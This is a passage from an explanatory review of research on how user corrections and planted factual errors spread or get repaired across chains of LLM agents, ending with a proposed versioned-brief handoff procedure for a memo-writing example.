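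Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks after a correction, compared with 4 when it never received the correction, so it used the new information. But without a single-turn control, we can't tell how many of the 76 failures came from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

One of their cases shows how an old framing can survive outside the conversation. The user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, and later adds that the trip starts at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the field and has the map recalculate the route before answering. The second worker's half-written draft poses a similar risk, because the old headings are still in the file even if the worker receives the new brief.

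Redirecting an agent seems to add fairly little work. When the user added a detail, the six models averaged 38 to 1,699 more tokens than without the interruption, and their average number of actions changed by less than one.

### How a planted error changes along a chain

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces factual errors through a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates with them, a writer turns the results into a report, and a reviewer checks it. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can't compare the report with the filings and can check only whether it is consistent with itself.

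After the first stage, the experimenters changed 346 numbers. In their example, they changed a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from the false figure, the writer explains it as "cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the report. Singh and Pawar describe this as a move through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. The mistake about the memo's audience could spread the same way, from a line in the brief to the outline to the tone of the finished memo, which a reviewer would find consistent.

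They then placed a program after each of the first three agents to compare the numbers with reference values. The share of errors that escaped was 24.6 per cent at the first check, 48.3 per cent at the second and 89.3 per cent at the third. If the checks worked independently, the share that escaped all of them would be

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

or about 37 of the 346 errors. In fact, 56 errors (16.2 per cent) survived into the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to changes in how the agents wrote the numbers, such as rounding. But the checks also weren't independent. Together they caught 76.9 per cent of the errors, while the first check alone caught 75.4 per cent, so nearly everything that got past the first check got past the other two as well.

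The rise to 89.3 per cent probably exaggerates how hard late errors are to catch. The escape rates seem to be shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. About a quarter of the errors remained in the writer's text, and the third check flagged 10.7 per cent of the original total, so it may have caught more than 40 per cent of those that remained.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to put the first check right after the first agent, add one after the second agent if they have the resources, and skip the third check if resources are short. They report that a single check at the end left 58.4 per cent of errors in the report, only slightly better than the 60.7 per cent with no check. That comparison puts late checks at a disadvantage, because the final check could only flag errors, with no agent left to fix them. A reviewer that can send the memo back might do much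 better, provided it has the right brief.

The advice to check early still makes sense for corrections, because before the workers start, the board framing is one line in a brief that the planner can replace. Once the second worker has finished, the framing appears throughout the draft.

Flagging an error also didn't guarantee that the right value replaced it. In 87 of the 266 cases the checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent didn't carry the correct one forward, which left a gap in the report. The three checks added only about 0.9 seconds, but the quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the single check at the end. For the memo, this suggests sending the workers a complete new brief instead of the old one with a note that the audience was wrong.

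### When later agents remove errors

Errors don't always grow as agents pass work along. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more unsupported claims. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

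They also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of them, weakened 19.4 per cent, preserved the error in 21.3 per cent, and amplified 7.3 per cent. It deleted another 11.4 per cent, so some of the improvement came from saying less, which fits the small loss of accuracy.

Differences between the models explain part of the fall. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama-3-70B always last, since the average score reported for Llama is identical to the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains. Each step along the chain therefore also changed the model, and Llama had the best score of the three. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, worse than those that ended with Llama (0.263 and 0.271) but better than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first.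 Later agents thus seem to remove some errors, but fewer than the headline figures imply.

Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original prompt and all the earlier answers, whereas each agent in Singh and Pawar's financial chain received only the previous agent's text. This is the most useful difference between the two studies. Access to the prompt is a plausible reason for the improvement, since a reviewer can work out that a polished board memo is the wrong document only if it has the user's correction. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the tasks, errors and scores also differ.

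### Errors that begin with the planner

If the planner misses the user's correction, no other agent has it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested how much depends on the first agent. For each of 673 multiple-choice questions, a planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with that answer in view, and a critic made the final decision. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding questions to 40.5 per cent for GPT-4o on general exam questions.

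Barrak attributes most of the team's unrepaired failures to the planner. However, the scoring rule attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong. All three might have failed a hard question anyway, so the rule can't show that the planner misled the others.

Later agents also repaired more of the planner's errors than the published repair rates suggest. Those rates range from 1.3 to 10.0 per cent and are probably shares of all questions, including those the planner got right. GPT-4o was wrong in 213 of 526 attempts as the planner on the exam questions, but its two teams gave only 84 wrong final answers. The executor and critic must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors, or about 60 per cent.

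This result is encouraging about bad plans in general, but it is weaker evidence about lost corrections, because every agent in the experiment had the original question and could solve it again. If the brief doesn't mention that the user has changed the memo's purpose, the second worker can't work that out from it.

Barrak also reports large gains from structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its output in a fixed, validated format. On the coding questions, the accuracy of a team of three Claude Sonnet 4 agents rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent. Most of this gain can't have come from the handoffs. Claude scored 53.5 per cent on these questions when working alone, but as the planner in the structured team it was right about 96 per cent of the time before any handoff. The new prompts or the way the software recorded answers seem more likely causes. The structured teams also cost about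 two to three times as much as single models, with median delays of 20 to 25 seconds in the slower set-ups.

### Asking a question at the handoff

Another way to protect a handoff is to question it before the next agent starts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) read 824 logs from agent teams and sorted the errors at handoffs into four types:

| Error | Share of errors in the logs (%) | Possible form in the memo | Settled by one question (%) |
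|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 29.1 | The brief omits the correction | 82.5 |
| Reference that shifts | 27.3 | "The review" means different meetings to different agents | 58.3 |
| Corrupted result | 36.8 | The brief gives the wrong time for the outage | 75.4 |
| Wrong agent for the job | 6.8 | The fact-finder has to choose the tone | 49.5 |

AgentAsk puts a small model at each handoff between agents. The model reads the outgoing message and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. It first learns from a stronger model's examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards questions that settle the problem and penalises repeated ones.

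Across five benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and coding, AgentAsk raised the average scores of four existing agent systems by 3.3 to 3.5 points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions instead raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points. In one test on maths problems, AgentAsk added 8 per cent to the response time and 4.9 per cent to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29 and 34 per cent.

None of these tests involves a user's correction. The last column of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts an error as settled if AgentAsk doesn't need to ask again, even if the answer was wrong. If AgentAsk asked the second worker which review the memo was for, the worker would confidently answer "the board meeting", and the matter would appear settled. The question has to go to the planner, or to the user if the planner isn't sure.

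### Counting a report of an error as an error

Anyone who measures how a stale framing spreads also has to decide what counts as spreading. If a reviewer writes, "The second worker's draft is still for a board meeting," the reviewer is reporting the old framing without adopting it, but a judge that flags every mention would count the sentence as residue.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents this mistake in Rodrigues's own work. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination. The first version of the study, from June 2026, concluded that errors spread when every agent received its teammates' full messages. The outputs from those runs no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored a later set that showed the same pattern. In that set, the original judge's error score had risen from 0.289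 to 0.554 when the agents shared their messages.

Three judge models produced the new scores by classifying each output according to whether it asserted a wrong value, attributed it to someone else, gave the correct value, or didn't mention the fact. Sharing messages changed the score by −0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004) when only assertions were counted, and raised it by 0.200 when mentions were counted as well. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the original conclusion.

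The new result isn't final either, because it relies on ten trials with shared messages and no human has yet checked the judges' labels. In 40 more trials per condition, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 when two judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 when one judge's label was enough. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did adopt the wrong destination.

An evaluator testing the memo should use the same four labels and report assertions and attributions separately. Rodrigues also recommends including a case where an agent is known to assert the error, to confirm that the score can detect it. In the memo test, this case could be a run in which nobody corrects the planner.

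### A handoff procedure

The following procedure is designed to protect the correction at all six points. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Pass on the user's own words.** Every handoff includes the original request and the correction in full, next to the planner's instructions. The reviewer receives them directly from the planner and not through a worker.
2. **Mark assumptions.** The planner separates what the user said from what it guessed, as in the memory records described earlier.
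3. **Number each version of the brief.** Every output carries the number of the brief behind it, and a program rejects any output with an old number.
4. **Broadcast withdrawals.** When the brief changes, the software sends the new version to every agent that received the old one, including the reviewer, and stops work in progress.
5. **Redo what depended on the old version.** The planner lists which results are still valid and which need to be made again.

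After the correction, the planner's second brief might look like this:

| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | 2, replaces 1 |
| User's words | The original request and the correction, in full |
| Confirmed | Memo for an engineering postmortem that explains why the rollout failed |
| Assumed | Readers already know the system |
| Keep | Timeline of the outage |
| Redo | Outline, opening, tone and all review comments |

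The version number identifies the brief a worker received, but the worker may still have followed an earlier one, so the reviewer still has to look for traces of the board memo, such as an opening about strategy.

Broadcasting a withdrawal can also backfire. Varshney and Yadav found that a model followed more of the withdrawn rules when its input named them as withdrawn. An agent that has never seen the first brief should therefore receive only the second. The second worker has already read the first brief, so the safest option is to stop it and start a new worker with the second brief and the outage timeline. This loses any good ideas in the unfinished draft but also removes the headings that a redirected worker might keep.

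Deciding what to redo is harder. *GitHarness* (2026) points out that reusing all the earlier work leaves stale content, while redoing everything may change parts that were fine. It links each version of the requirements to the work done under it, so an agent can return to a suitable earlier state. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to permissions. When a user revises an instruction, the system cancels only the permissions that depended on the changed part and requests only those now missing. It improved safety and task success with three models on two kinds of task.

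*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that an agent can be only as flexible as its actions are reversible. If the second worker has already emailed the draft to the board, a new brief won't undo that. Agents should hold irreversible actions until the reviewer has checked the result against the latest version of the brief.

The evidence for the five steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
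| User's own words | Indirect: errors fell when every agent had the original prompt, but other conditions differed too | Longer inputs at every handoff |
| Marked assumptions | Labels on sources worked well for stored memories, but nobody has tested them in briefs | Extra work for the planner and some questions for the user |
| Version numbers | No separate test, only use within larger systems | Changes to the software, but no extra model calls |
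| Broadcast withdrawals | Indirect: larger models did well with a current note and badly with only an outdated one | One message per agent, and some lost work |
| Redone work | Wang and colleagues report gains for permissions, but not for written work | Potentially high, and some actions are irreversible |

A developer who can't do all of this should start with the user's own words and the version numbers, which take the least work. Together they deal with the most serious fault in the example, which is that the worker and the reviewer never received the correction.

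A job as small as one memo may not need a team of agents. On Barrak's exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.4 per cent alone and 93.5 per cent as a team of three. A single agent can still keep using the board framing after a correction, but the user has only one agent to correct.
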